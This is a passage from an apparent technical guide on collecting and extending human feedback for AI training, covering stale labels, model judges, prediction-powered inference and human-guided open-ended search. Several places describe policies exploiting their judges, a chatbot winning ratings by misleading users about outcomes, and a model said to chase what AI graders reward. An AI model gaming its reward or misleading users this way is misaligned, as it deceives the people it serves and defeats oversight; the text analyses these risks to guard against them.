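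Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which had follow-up ratings. Trust changed between the first and second ratings, mostly downwards, and participants attributed the changes to things they had since checked or reconsidered. The evidence is weak because the sample is tiny and the result for trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The extension asked about six qualities, and a study that tests six independent measures has about a one-in-four chance of at least one such result by luck. But the study shows that a team can collect delayed judgements during ordinary use.

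Waiting for the real outcome isn't always practical, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating it. After a user decides to buy something on a chatbot's advice, a model predicts whether the product will meet the user's needs, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback. With immediate feedback, a chatbot can earn a high rating by making the user expect a good result, even if the product is unsuitable. Showing the simulated outcome first reduces the incentive to do this. The feedback is only as reliable as the simulation, so a team should check a sample of simulated outcomes against real ones.

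Delayed outcomes can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose users eventually undo 10% of an agent's edits, but only half of those within a week. A team that counts every surviving edit as a success will measure a failure rate of 10% on an old model's edits and 5% on a new model's week-old edits, even if the models are equally good. The team should instead compare how many of each model's edits are undone within the same period, such as seven days. It can use quick reactions to update the model often, and the slower results to decide which of those reactions deserve a high reward.

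### When people change their minds

A label can also become out of date because raters' standards have changed. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who watch an agent learn may reward it for trying at first, then expect it to succeed, so they could give the same behaviour a good score early on and a bad one later. Similar behaviour did receive inconsistent scores on tasks that needed longer planning and exploration, although shifting standards are only one possible explanation. Comparisons should be less affected than scores, because a stricter rater may still prefer the same one of two outputs.

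Comparisons go out of date when people start to want something different. For example, a company may change its rules on medical advice, or users may get tired of a style they once liked. Collecting labels on new outputs won't correct the old labels, so the team has to relabel the old comparisons or remove them.

### Monitoring label age and deciding what to relabel

A team can use the following routine to find out which labels still help and which need replacing. The numbers are starting points to adjust for the project.

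1. **Record where each label came from.** The team saves the model version, the rater, the version of the instructions, and the times when the system produced the output, the rater judged it and training first used the label. It also saves the probability that the model gave to each token, which step 3 needs.

2. **Find the slowest stage.** Every week, the team checks the typical time spent at each stage and the time within which 90% of labels pass through it. A good average can hide a specialist subject whose labels arrive a month late.

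3. **Measure how far the policy has moved.** For a sample of labelled outputs, the team calculates how much the natural logarithm of each token's probability has changed, ignoring the sign, and takes the average. Li and colleagues use this measure on partly written answers. A value of zero means that the probabilities haven't changed, and 0.1 means that they have typically changed by about 10%. This takes no human time, but it can miss a new behaviour that is still rare.

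4. **Test the reward model on current outputs.** The team repeats the test that it used to choose a schedule, with a few hundred comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, and looks at the results for each subject as well as overall.

5. **Ask some old questions again.** Every month or so, the team mixes about 400 old comparisons into raters' normal work. It measures how often the new answers match the old ones, then compares that with how often two raters agree when they judge a pair in the same week. If both figures are around 72%, preferences probably haven't changed. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a drop to 60% would be a clear sign of change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends calibration tasks and regular audits to catch changes in how raters judge. These help the team tell whether users want something new or raters have drifted away from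 the instructions.

The results of steps 4 and 5 show what to do next.

| Answers to old questions | Reward model on current outputs | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Accurate | Keep the labels and continue monitoring |
| Unchanged | Inaccurate | Keep the old labels and collect new ones on current outputs |
| Changed | Accurate | Remove the affected old labels |
| Changed | Inaccurate | Relabel the affected comparisons and collect new ones on current outputs |

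If raters have drifted from instructions that are still correct, the team should retrain the raters before it collects anything else.

The team rarely needs to relabel everything. Suppose it has 60,000 comparisons and changes a rule that affects 3,000 of them. At one minute each, relabelling those 3,000 takes 50 hours, while the full set would take 1,000. At 30 minutes each, the 3,000 take 1,500 hours, so the team should first relabel a random 200, which takes 100 hours. If hardly any answers change beyond the usual disagreement between raters, it can keep the remaining labels. If many change, it should remove all 3,000 from training and start by relabelling those most like the current policy's outputs and those where a mistake would be serious. The comparisons set aside for testing need the same treatment, because a reward model that has learned the new rule will score lower on a test that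 still contains the old answers.

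## Using model judgements to extend a limited supply of human labels

A model can give most of the judgements that a large project needs. In one 2025 experiment, people labelled only 6% or 7% of the comparisons, and the resulting policies scored slightly higher than ones trained entirely on human labels. But a model that judges one version of the policy well can fail on the next, so people have to keep checking it on the policy's latest outputs throughout training.

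### Reward models and written principles

An ordinary reward model already judges outputs in place of people, as in the training runs by Yin and colleagues and in Google DeepMind's study of active querying, but it has to learn from human labels first. A general language model can follow written instructions, so it can start judging before a project has any labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic made this approach well known with the reinforcement learning stage of *Constitutional AI* (2022).

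1. A model wrote pairs of answers to requests that could lead to harm.
2. A model chose the better answer in each pair according to a written principle, drawn at random from a short list.
3. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness.
4. The policy trained against that reward model.

Models made all of the roughly 183,000 harmlessness comparisons, while people made about 135,000 for helpfulness. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained one summarising policy on a model's comparisons and another on human ones. Human raters preferred the first policy to a model trained only by imitation 71% of the time, and the second 73% of the time, so replacing the human labels made little difference on that task.

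Newer judges still often disagree with people. GPT-5.2's choices matched human choices on 68% of chatbot comparisons in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). Individual human votes are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score well below 100%.

Human labels can also serve as worked examples for the judge. For each new pair, Liu and colleagues retrieved similar pairs that people had already labelled and put them in the prompt. Several strong models then judged the pair repeatedly, with the two answers in random order, and the team combined their verdicts. After each round, the team checked progress against a separate set of human labels. In *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Singh (2026) suggests asking people for a rubric instead of inferring their standards from thousands of comparisons. A rubric is hard to write, but a model can then apply it to any number of outputs.

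### Sending difficult cases to people

A team can have a model judge the easy comparisons and people judge the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) identified the difficult cases by looking for judgements that didn't fit the general pattern.

1. GPT-4o judged every pair in the dataset.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on those judgements, then measured how much higher it scored each pair's supposed winner than its loser.
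3. They kept the judgements with a large gap. Where the reward model strongly favoured the supposed loser, they reversed the judgement without asking anyone.
4. They took human labels for doubtful pairs, starting with those where the reward model leaned towards the supposed loser.
5. They retrained the reward model on the reliable judgements and several copies of each human label, then repeated the process for up to five rounds.
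6. The final reward model judged the whole dataset again.

On general conversation, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 74.7% of the time, and the reward model agreed 89.6% of the time with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the dataset raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, then compared the trained policies with the starting model. Policies trained on the final judgements won 58.1% of comparisons on conversation and 62.3% on summaries, while policies trained entirely on human labels won 55.7% and 60.2%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs gave win rates of only 52.5% and 59.8%.

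For a project of 60,000 one-minute comparisons, labelling 6% would take 60 hours instead of 1,000. A team with ordinary raters would probably save less. If two raters agree 72% of the time, as Stiennon and colleagues' raters did on summaries, no predictor can match individual labels more than about 83% of the time. The reward model in this experiment exceeded that limit, which suggests that the human labels were unusually consistent.

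Routing can also decide how many people label each case. For *CropReward* (2026), a project on cropping photographs, five models voted on each of 106,995 pairs of crops. Two people labelled a pair if the models were unanimous, four if one or two models disagreed with a clear majority, and six if the vote was closer. The people never saw the models' votes and supplied every final label. Having six people label every pair would have required about 642,000 judgements. Routing could reduce that to as few as about 214,000, depending on how often the models agreed. This is more cautious than Xu and colleagues' approach, because two people still label the pairs on which all five models make the same mistake.

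### Checking a critique instead of the output

For long outputs, a model can list possible faults and point to the passage where each occurs. A person then checks the listed faults, which takes less time than searching the whole output for them. Suppose a report takes two hours to judge from scratch, while checking five listed faults takes 20 minutes. If people also judge one report in ten from scratch, the average is 32 minutes per report, about a quarter of the two hours.

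The full readings are necessary because a person who only checks a critique can reject false criticisms but won't notice errors the critique missed. If the critic misses a fifth of serious errors, the policy gets no penalty for those errors and may learn to make them more often.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested model critics on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The evidence on time is less encouraging. Annotators for *Counsel* still needed 20 to 30 minutes per agent record with a model's flags to guide them. A team should time its own raters with and without critiques before it counts on saving time.

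### Combining a few human labels with many model judgements

Besides training a policy, a team needs to know how good its outputs are on average. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for estimating this from a small human sample and a large number of model judgements. In its simplest form,

estimate = average model score on many outputs + average (human score − model score) on the human sample

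The second term corrects the judge's bias. If the judge scores outputs 0.04 too high on average, the human sample will reveal this, give or take some random error, and the correction will subtract it. With N outputs scored only by the model and n scored by both, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of model scores) / N + (variance of human − model difference) / n

Suppose human scores have a variance of 0.25, the human–model difference has a variance of 0.10, and the team has 500 human labels. With very many model judgements, the first term is close to zero, so the variance of the estimate is about 0.10/500 = 0.0002. With human labels alone, the variance would be 0.25 divided by the number of labels, so matching 0.0002 would take 0.25/0.0002 = 1,250 labels. Adding the model judgements to the 500 labels reduces the margin of error from 4.4 percentage points to 2.8.

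The gain depends on having very many model judgements. If the model's scores also have a variance of 0.25, 1,000 model judgements make the 500 human labels worth only about 556, and 10,000 make them worth about 1,111.

When each output is scored as either acceptable (1) or not (0), human scores have a variance of 0.25 if half the outputs are acceptable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the difference between judge and human scores as the judge's error rate minus the square of its average bias. This variance is therefore 0.10 for a judge that is wrong one time in ten and errs equally in both directions.

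A judge that is wrong 32% of the time gives a variance of 0.32, which is worse than ignoring the judge. The solution is to multiply the judge's scores in both parts of the estimate by a number λ chosen from the data. The best λ is close to zero for a useless judge. With the best λ and very many model judgements, the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between human and model scores. The table assumes, as before, that half the outputs are acceptable and that errors are balanced.

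| Judge agrees with human label | Human labels saved | What 500 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 1,389 |
| 80% | 36% | 781 |
| 68% | 13% | 574 |
| 60% | 4% | 521 |

Moderate agreement therefore saves very little. *The RAT* (2026) similarly found that large numbers of judgements from an older model, GPT-4o mini, could not replace even a modest amount of human labelling. That judge often approved wrong answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half the human labels, whatever correction the team uses. The saving is therefore likely to shrink as the policy's accuracy approaches the judge's.

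Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six sets of translations that people had already scored. They hid most of the human scores and estimated the difference in quality between two translation systems from 20 to 200 human-scored passages and 800 scored only by software. When they relied on a language-model judge alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they used the human scores to correct the judge-based estimate, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

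They also found that the standard significance test can give too many false positives when the human sample is small, and that a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, is safer. Scoring both systems on the same passages almost always gave more precise results than scoring each on different passages. On one dataset, using different passages nearly tripled the variance of the human-only estimate.

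The method estimates an average. It doesn't identify which individual judgements are wrong, and it doesn't make 500 labels as useful as 1,250 for training a reward model.

### Why the human sample must be random and recent

The correction works only if the judge makes the same mistakes, equally often, on the human sample as on the rest of the outputs. Suppose a judge overrates bulleted answers by 0.2 and is right on average about everything else. The old policy used bullets in 5% of its answers, so the judge overrated the human sample by an average of 0.01. The new policy uses them in 60%, so the judge overrates its answers by an average of 0.12. A team that reuses the old correction will overestimate the new policy's quality by 0.11, or 11 points, which is nearly four times the 2.8-point margin of error. Adding more model judgements would make the estimate look more precise but wouldn't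 reduce this bias.

Labelling only difficult cases overstates the judge's average error. Suppose 10% of outputs are doubtful, and the judge wrongly approves 30% of those and 2% of the rest. Its approval rate is then 4.8 points too high, but a team that sent only doubtful cases to people would subtract 30. The team can combine labels from doubtful and other cases to estimate the average error if it knows each output's chance of selection. For example, people could label every doubtful case and a random one in 20 of the others, and the team could count each label from the second group 20 times.

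In active querying, earlier answers determine what people see next. Most prediction-powered methods assume this doesn't happen, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a version for ranking models from adaptively chosen comparisons. *Metric Match* (2026) uses judgements from several models, rather than random sampling, to pick a representative set of outputs for people to check. This cut the number of labels needed to measure a judge's reliability by 32.5% on average. Teams without a method like these should sample at random.

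### Can fixed human effort support unlimited training?

The argument for unlimited training depends on what a judge learned before the project began. It may have learned from pretraining that a medical claim is false or that a piece of code is insecure, even if no rater on the project labelled such an example. Aouad and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to such a judge, because their proof assumes that all information about quality comes from the labels. A team can also replace its judge with a better model without collecting any labels.

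However, general knowledge isn't enough for a judge to predict what a particular group of people wants. When Xu and colleagues ran their procedure for five rounds without human labels, agreement with people rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% on conversation and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries. With human labels in each round, it reached 87.7% and 83.7%.

The judge and the policy may also share errors, since they have learned from similar text and are sometimes versions of the same model. If both believe a false claim, training rewards it. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. When the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as

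n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth two.

Even rare errors become common when training selects for them. Suppose one output in 1,000 fools the judge into giving the highest possible score. The judge would look excellent on a random sample of 500. But if it picked the best of 1,000 outputs, about 63% of the time it would pick one that had fooled it, assuming no other output reached the top score. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz thought the model was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not an experimental result.

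Judges are also weaker on work for which even experts lack clear standards. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who worked individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

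Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The margin of error for each model was about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance, and most of the other models tested were within that margin of it.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and models often used the examples to guess which techniques particular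 researchers liked.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal, plus four for discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search. More effort might raise both scores. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*), two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it, so newer models had not closed the gap.

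At 60% agreement, a judge would save about 4% of human labels under the assumptions in the table above. Before discussion, researchers agreed with those outside their pair only 53% of the time. Discussing and keeping only judgements with strong confidence raised this to 68%. On a task like this, a team would gain more from improving its human labels than from adding model judgements.

A fixed set of human labels therefore can't safely support unlimited training, but a fixed number of new labels for each version of the policy can support a very large number of model judgements on that version. Checking 20 versions with 500 labels each takes 10,000 labels, however many outputs each version produces. Collecting them takes 167 hours at one minute per label, but 20,000 hours at two hours per label.

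### How many human checks to keep and where

The number of checks depends on how precisely the team needs to know average quality. For a 95% margin of error of m, with very many model judgements and no λ, it needs about

n = 3.84 × (variance of human − model difference) / m²

human labels. With a variance of 0.10, a margin of 3 percentage points takes 427 labels and a margin of 5 points takes 154. Human labels alone would take 1,067 and 384. The team can estimate the variance by having people and the judge score the same 200 random outputs from the current policy. If it is close to 0.25 or higher, people should do most of the judging until the team has a better judge.

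Each version that the team might release needs a new random sample of human labels. A policy that changes every few hours needs one whenever its outputs have changed noticeably, rather than after every update. The team should track how the average human–model difference changes from one sample to the next. With 500 labels in each sample and a variance of 0.10 in the differences, a change of more than 0.04 in the average is unlikely to be chance. If the judge overrates the policy by that much more than before, the team should pause training and label more of the new outputs.

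People should check some of the outputs that the judge approved with confidence, because reviewing only doubtful cases will miss the judge's confident mistakes. If they find no errors in 300 randomly chosen approvals, the true error rate among approvals is probably below 1%. People should also read the highest-scoring outputs, where exploitation of the judge appears first. Because these extra checks are meant to find faults, the team should leave them out of the average unless it corrects for how it chose them.

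The labels used to test the judge must stay separate from those used to train it or included in its prompt. Otherwise the judge may do well on the test because it has already seen the answers.

In subjects where one mistake can do serious harm, people should judge every output that affects a decision, even if the model judge has a good record. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts model ratings in place of human ones for well-defined, low-stakes questions, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment and mental health.

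## Supplying feedback to a search that keeps producing new kinds of output

In an open-ended search, models can evaluate outputs of kinds that people have already labelled, but each new kind may need human labels before anyone can trust a model's evaluation of it. How fast the search can run therefore depends more on how many new kinds it finds than on how many outputs it produces.

### Keeping the best of each kind

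Quality diversity is a family of search methods that look for many kinds of solution and keep the best one found of each kind. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into a grid. In a search for pictures of a bear in a national park, one axis could be the size of the bear and the other the landscape, and each picture would get a score for how well it fits the description.

| | Rocks | Forest | Water |
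|---|---|---|---|
| Small bear | 62 | 70 | – |
| Medium bear | 75 | 81 | – |
| Large bear | 68 | – | – |

The search makes small random changes to pictures in the grid, then scores each result and finds the cell it belongs in. Suppose it makes three new pictures.

- A medium bear in a forest scores 78. Its cell already holds an 81, so the search discards it, although it beats the other four pictures in the grid.
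- A small bear among rocks scores 66 and replaces the 62.
- A large bear in water scores only 55, but its cell is empty, so the search keeps it.

Changes to the weak picture may later lead to good pictures that the search would never reach from the picture that scored 81. Researchers measure progress by coverage, the share of cells that are full, and by the QD score, the sum of all the scores in the grid. Keeping the weak picture raises coverage from five of the nine cells to six, and the QD score from 356 to 415.

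Somebody has to choose the axes, and the search ignores any difference the axes don't capture. On this grid, a photograph and a painting of a small bear among rocks share a cell, so the search discards one.

### Learning the axes from people's judgements

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, proposed learning the axes from people instead. Their method works as follows.

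1. Software describes each solution by a list of features, such as the 512 numbers that an image model computes for a picture.
2. A weighted sum of the features gives each of two numbers, which fix the solution's place in the grid.
3. A rater sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first.
4. Training adjusts the weights to fit these answers.
5. The search runs for a while on the resulting grid. Raters then judge some of the solutions it has found, training updates the weights, and the search sorts its solutions into a new grid.

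The fourth step uses a triplet loss. Let z₁ be the position of the first solution, z₂ the position of the one that the rater found more like it, and z₃ the position of the other. Then

loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between two positions and m is a margin. With m = 0.5, suppose the similar solution is 1.0 away from the first and the other is 1.2 away. The order is right but the gap is too small, so the loss is 0.3, and training pulls the similar solution closer and pushes the other away. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the loss is zero and the answer has no further effect. If the distances were 2.0 and 1.0, the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.5.

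These answers don't measure quality, so the score for each solution has to come from somewhere else. If nobody can write a project's goal as a formula, the project also needs ordinary comparisons.

### Updating the measures during the search

To test whether the updates matter, Ding and colleagues compared their method with a version that collected all its judgements on random solutions before the search began. Their method collected a quarter of the same total at the start and another quarter at each of three later points, after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run.

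The experiments used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the search looked for ways to bend a ten-jointed robot arm so that its tip reached as many places as possible. In the other, it looked for controllers that would take a robot to as many parts of a maze as possible. The table gives QD scores, calculated on a grid of true positions.

| | Updated | Learned beforehand | True measures |
|---|---|---|---|
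| Arm, all solutions | 72.5 | 54.5 | 74.8 |
| Arm, final archive | 56.4 | 31.8 | 74.8 |
| Maze, all solutions | 42.0 | 35.6 | 42.7 |
| Maze, final archive | 22.5 | 23.7 | 42.7 |

"All solutions" counts everything the search found, while "final archive" counts only what its own grid still held at the end. On the "all solutions" count, updating recovered most of what the true measures would have given. The final archives were much worse because the learned grids had put solutions that were actually different into the same cell and kept only one. On the maze, the version that learned beforehand ended with a slightly better archive than the version that updated, though the gap is about the size of the variation between runs.

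AURORA learns its axes from the data without any judgements, so comparing against it helps separate the effect of judgements from the effect of updating the axes. On the maze, AURORA scored 35.9 with axes fixed beforehand and 40.0 with axes it kept updating. Most of the gain there seems to come from updating, whatever the axes are based on. On the arm, the best version of AURORA reached only 53.0, so the judgements made a large difference.

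In both tasks, a program made the judgements instead of a person, using the true positions of the arm's tip or the robot. The features also made learning easy. In the maze, they recorded where the robot was at every moment, so training only had to pick out the last position. For the arm, a weighted sum of the features could give the tip's exact position. This probably explains why 1,000 judgements were enough for a search through 100,000 arm positions, and 200 for a search through 200,000 maze controllers.

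Real raters would also make mistakes. Reversing 5% of the answers on the arm hardly changed the score. It fell to 68.3 with 10% reversed and to 62.6 with 20%, which is still better than learning beforehand from perfect answers. If people agreed about similarity as often as they did about Reddit summaries, 72% of the time, each would be wrong about 17% of the time, close to the highest error rate tested, 20%.

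A third experiment searched for varied pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. During the search, DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 sets of three images that people had labelled, supplied 10,000 judgements. People rated only the results, comparing them with the best-scoring pictures from an equally large random sample. They preferred the search's pictures by 58% to 32% and found them more varied by 67% to 25%. For pictures of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most raters thought the search's set was more varied, but more than half preferred the other set. The experiment had no version with measures learned beforehand, so it gives no evidence about updating them.

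### Does held-out accuracy show when there is enough feedback?

Ding and colleagues argue that their method scales to more complex tasks, partly because a team can tell during training whether it has enough feedback. When they varied the number of judgements for the arm task, the QD score rose with the model's accuracy on judgements held back for testing. They argue that a team can therefore stop collecting judgements once that accuracy is high.

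This assumes that the held-out judgements resemble the ones the search will need next. That holds for the arm, whose tip can only move around the same flat area, but not for a search that keeps producing new kinds of output. Suppose a similarity model is right 90% of the time about familiar kinds and 50% of the time about a new one. A test set from last week contains no examples of the new kind, so measured accuracy stays at 90%. Even in a fresh test set where 5% of the questions involve the new kind, accuracy falls only to 88%, and that drop is smaller than the 3-point margin of error for 400 questions. The team would see the problem only by testing the new kind separately.

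The researchers also expected the learned measures to become more robust, so they asked for judgements less and less often, and for none in the second half of the run. But an open-ended search may produce its strangest outputs in the second half.

### Can a fixed amount of human work supply the rest?

The other part of the argument is that people needn't supply all the judgements. A model trained on a fixed set of human judgements can make the rest, as DreamSim did for the pictures. This works if what the model learned about similarity also applies to whatever the search finds.

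When the search in the experiment was asked for pictures of an urban downtown, it produced scenes by day and by night that otherwise looked much alike. Ding and colleagues think the most likely reason is that DreamSim doesn't generalise well to different appearances of cityscapes, and they suggest collecting human feedback in a more diverse and strategic way. City streets are a common subject, and Stable Diffusion can only make pictures of broadly familiar types. A search that wrote programs or designed machines could move much further from its training labels.

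The claim holds for a search that finds a limited number of kinds and then varies them. Suppose people have to make 100 judgements about each new kind before a model can place it reliably. A search that stops at 50 kinds needs 5,000 judgements in total, however many outputs it produces, but one that keeps finding 50 new kinds a week needs 5,000 more judgements every week.

A learned map is still useful because asking people about every combination would be impractical. With 100 known kinds, adding one more creates 14,850 new questions of the form "is A more like B or C?" If the map is good, 100 answers are enough to place the new kind on it, and the map predicts the other answers.

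### How many judgements a map needs

The number of judgements needed depends heavily on the features. In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method at the same time and tested it on simulated walking robots. They wanted to find gaits that used the feet in different proportions, so that a damaged robot could switch to another gait. Their model had to infer these proportions from recordings of the robots' movements, and they used 25,000 judgements, compared with 1,000 for the arm. At ten seconds per judgement, that would take 69 hours. Using 10,000 made the model less accurate.

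Their raters say which two of three solutions are most alike and which two are most different. This question has six possible answers, so each answer can carry more information than one to Ding and colleagues' two-way question. As in the arm and maze experiments, a program supplied the answers. The model got both parts right between 31% and 72% of the time, depending on the robot; guessing would do so 17% of the time. Searches that used the true measures still had QD scores about two and a half times as high on average.

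Wang and colleagues report that their method did better overall than Ding and colleagues' method. But they collected every judgement before the search and changed only the loss function, so they compared two ways of fitting the same judgements. Nobody has yet shown how either method performs when real people judge the outputs of a search as it runs.

### Spreading the work over a crowd

People have guided open-ended searches directly for decades. In interactive evolution, a person picks the most appealing outputs, software makes variations of them, and the person picks again. The obstacle is that people tire after judging relatively few generations, according to *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018). One remedy is to confine the search to a single class of images, such as faces or shoes, so that users waste less time on hopeless candidates. But that also rules out the new kinds of output that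 an open-ended search is supposed to find.

A better remedy is to let people continue each other's work. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024) suggests spreading ratings over different users at different times. The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. Users chose among 15 images at a time and published the results they liked, and anyone could continue from a published image (*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, 2012).

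The surviving record contains 9,758 published images, or three to four a day. Users went through just over 20 generations on average before publishing, so they viewed roughly 300 images for each one they published, or about three million in all. They could make each choice at a glance, but a crowd would take far longer to judge business plans this way.

The crowd's choices were also hard to replace with a formula. One line of Picbreeder images ran from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. A search that scored images by their resemblance to a car would have discarded the face. Other researchers set Picbreeder's skull and butterfly as explicit goals for the same evolutionary algorithm, but failed to rediscover them.

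*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users. In each run, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose, published and rated 2,000 images. Higher numbers in the table are better.

| Who chose | Recognisable objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
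| One model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The same model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

A single model tended to publish dozens of trivial variations on the same form. Giving it 1,000 different personalities, each described in a sentence or so, appeared to solve this, and the measured variety of meaning exceeded the human figure. But the measure relied on captions written by a model, and it gave extremely high scores to noisy patterns that depicted nothing. These made up 10–20% of the images in archives with many personalities. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, inputs that fool a neural network. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

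### Models as judges of what is interesting

A search also needs a way to identify which discoveries are worth pursuing. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a language model for this, reasoning that it had learned from people's writing what they find interesting. They trained an agent in a simplified version of the game Minecraft with 15 worthwhile tasks, 90 dull ones such as "collect seven pieces of wood", and 1,023 impossible ones. Given the tasks the agent could already do, GPT-3 predicted which tasks people would find interesting. The training process then selected all other tasks a thousandth as often as it otherwise would have.

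The agent learned 14 of the 15 worthwhile tasks. It learned nine when training favoured any task on which it was improving, and three when training chose tasks at random. However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were dull, and most of these repeated a good task with a different number, so they were easy for the judge to identify. Zhang and colleagues expected any such judge to fail once a task generator trained against it. They proposed updating the judge with new human evaluations as often as necessary, which they called open-endedness with human feedback, but they didn't test this.

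A follow-up by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *OMNI-EPIC*, let the model write the program for each new task, so the range of tasks had no fixed limit. A second check compared each proposed task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejected it if it added nothing. Tasks were less varied when either the archive or the judge of interestingness was removed. The number of solved, interesting tasks kept rising throughout the runs, but a model decided which tasks counted as interesting. In a separate study, 50 people judged whether the robot had completed its task, and their judgments agreed with the system's automatic checks 73% of the time. They were not asked whether the tasks were interesting. Faldor and colleagues left open whether the judge would work on tasks far outside human experience.

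Mathematics offers a better test because mathematicians leave a record of the results they value. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) asked a 2024 language model to rate theorems from a large formal library. The model rated a theorem that mathematicians had singled out above another from the same field in 76% to 81% of pairs. It also gave high ranks to theorems that curators added to their lists only later.

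The same judge was much weaker on two decisions that come up constantly in an open-ended search. It picked the real theorem from a group of close variants 45% of the time, compared with 26% for guessing. Its ratings of new definitions were barely better than chance, at 55%. A definition's value depends on what people later do with it, which nobody can tell from its wording. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by their use.

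Evidence on newer judges is mixed. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, about the same as experts' scores with one another (0.57). In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), models agreed with experts on which of two research questions was less obvious 30–40% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 54% of the time. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found models' judgements of novelty brittle and warns against using them in place of human peer review.

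Part of the difference may come from what the judge has to compare. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), a model's scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.68 when the question was whether an idea was new relative to particular papers, but at only 0.50 when the question was whether the idea was new at all. A search should therefore show its judge the most similar items in the archive, as *OMNI-EPIC* does, instead of asking whether an item is new in general.

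Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, caution that a language model predicts what people would want to learn next, which may not be what a different kind of learner would gain most from. They also question whether the model can tell promising directions from dead ends in areas that no human has explored. The first objection matters less if the search is meant to serve people, since their interests are then the target. The second still matters, and it also applies to human raters, who may need time to study a new kind of output before their labels are informative.

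### When outputs arrive faster than judgements

Suppose 50 people each judge 60 items an hour, or 3,000 in total. If the search produces 10,000 new items an hour, they can judge 30% of them. If it produces a million, they can judge 0.3%, and judging everything would take nearly 17,000 people. If each item took half an hour to judge, the same 50 people could judge 1% of the 10,000 and 0.01% of the million.

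A small sample is enough to estimate average quality, but it can easily miss a new kind of output. If ten items of a new kind appear and raters judge a random 30% of all output, they have a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If they judge 0.3%, the chance is 3%. At that rate, about 1,000 items of the new kind would have to appear before raters had a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then the search may have built a great deal on them.

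A team can add computers much faster than people, so hiring more raters can't keep up with a search that keeps producing new kinds of output. The team has to direct its raters to the items that differ most from anything they have judged, and slow the search when there are too many such items.

### Sampling, alarms and pauses

The following procedure is for a search that makes a million items an hour and has 3,000 human judgements to use on them. It is untested, and its numbers are starting points.

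1. Raters spend 1,000 judgements an hour on random items, including ones that the search discarded. The team compares their answers with the model's predictions. The sample has to include discarded items because a model that mistakes a new kind for an old one will throw most of it away.

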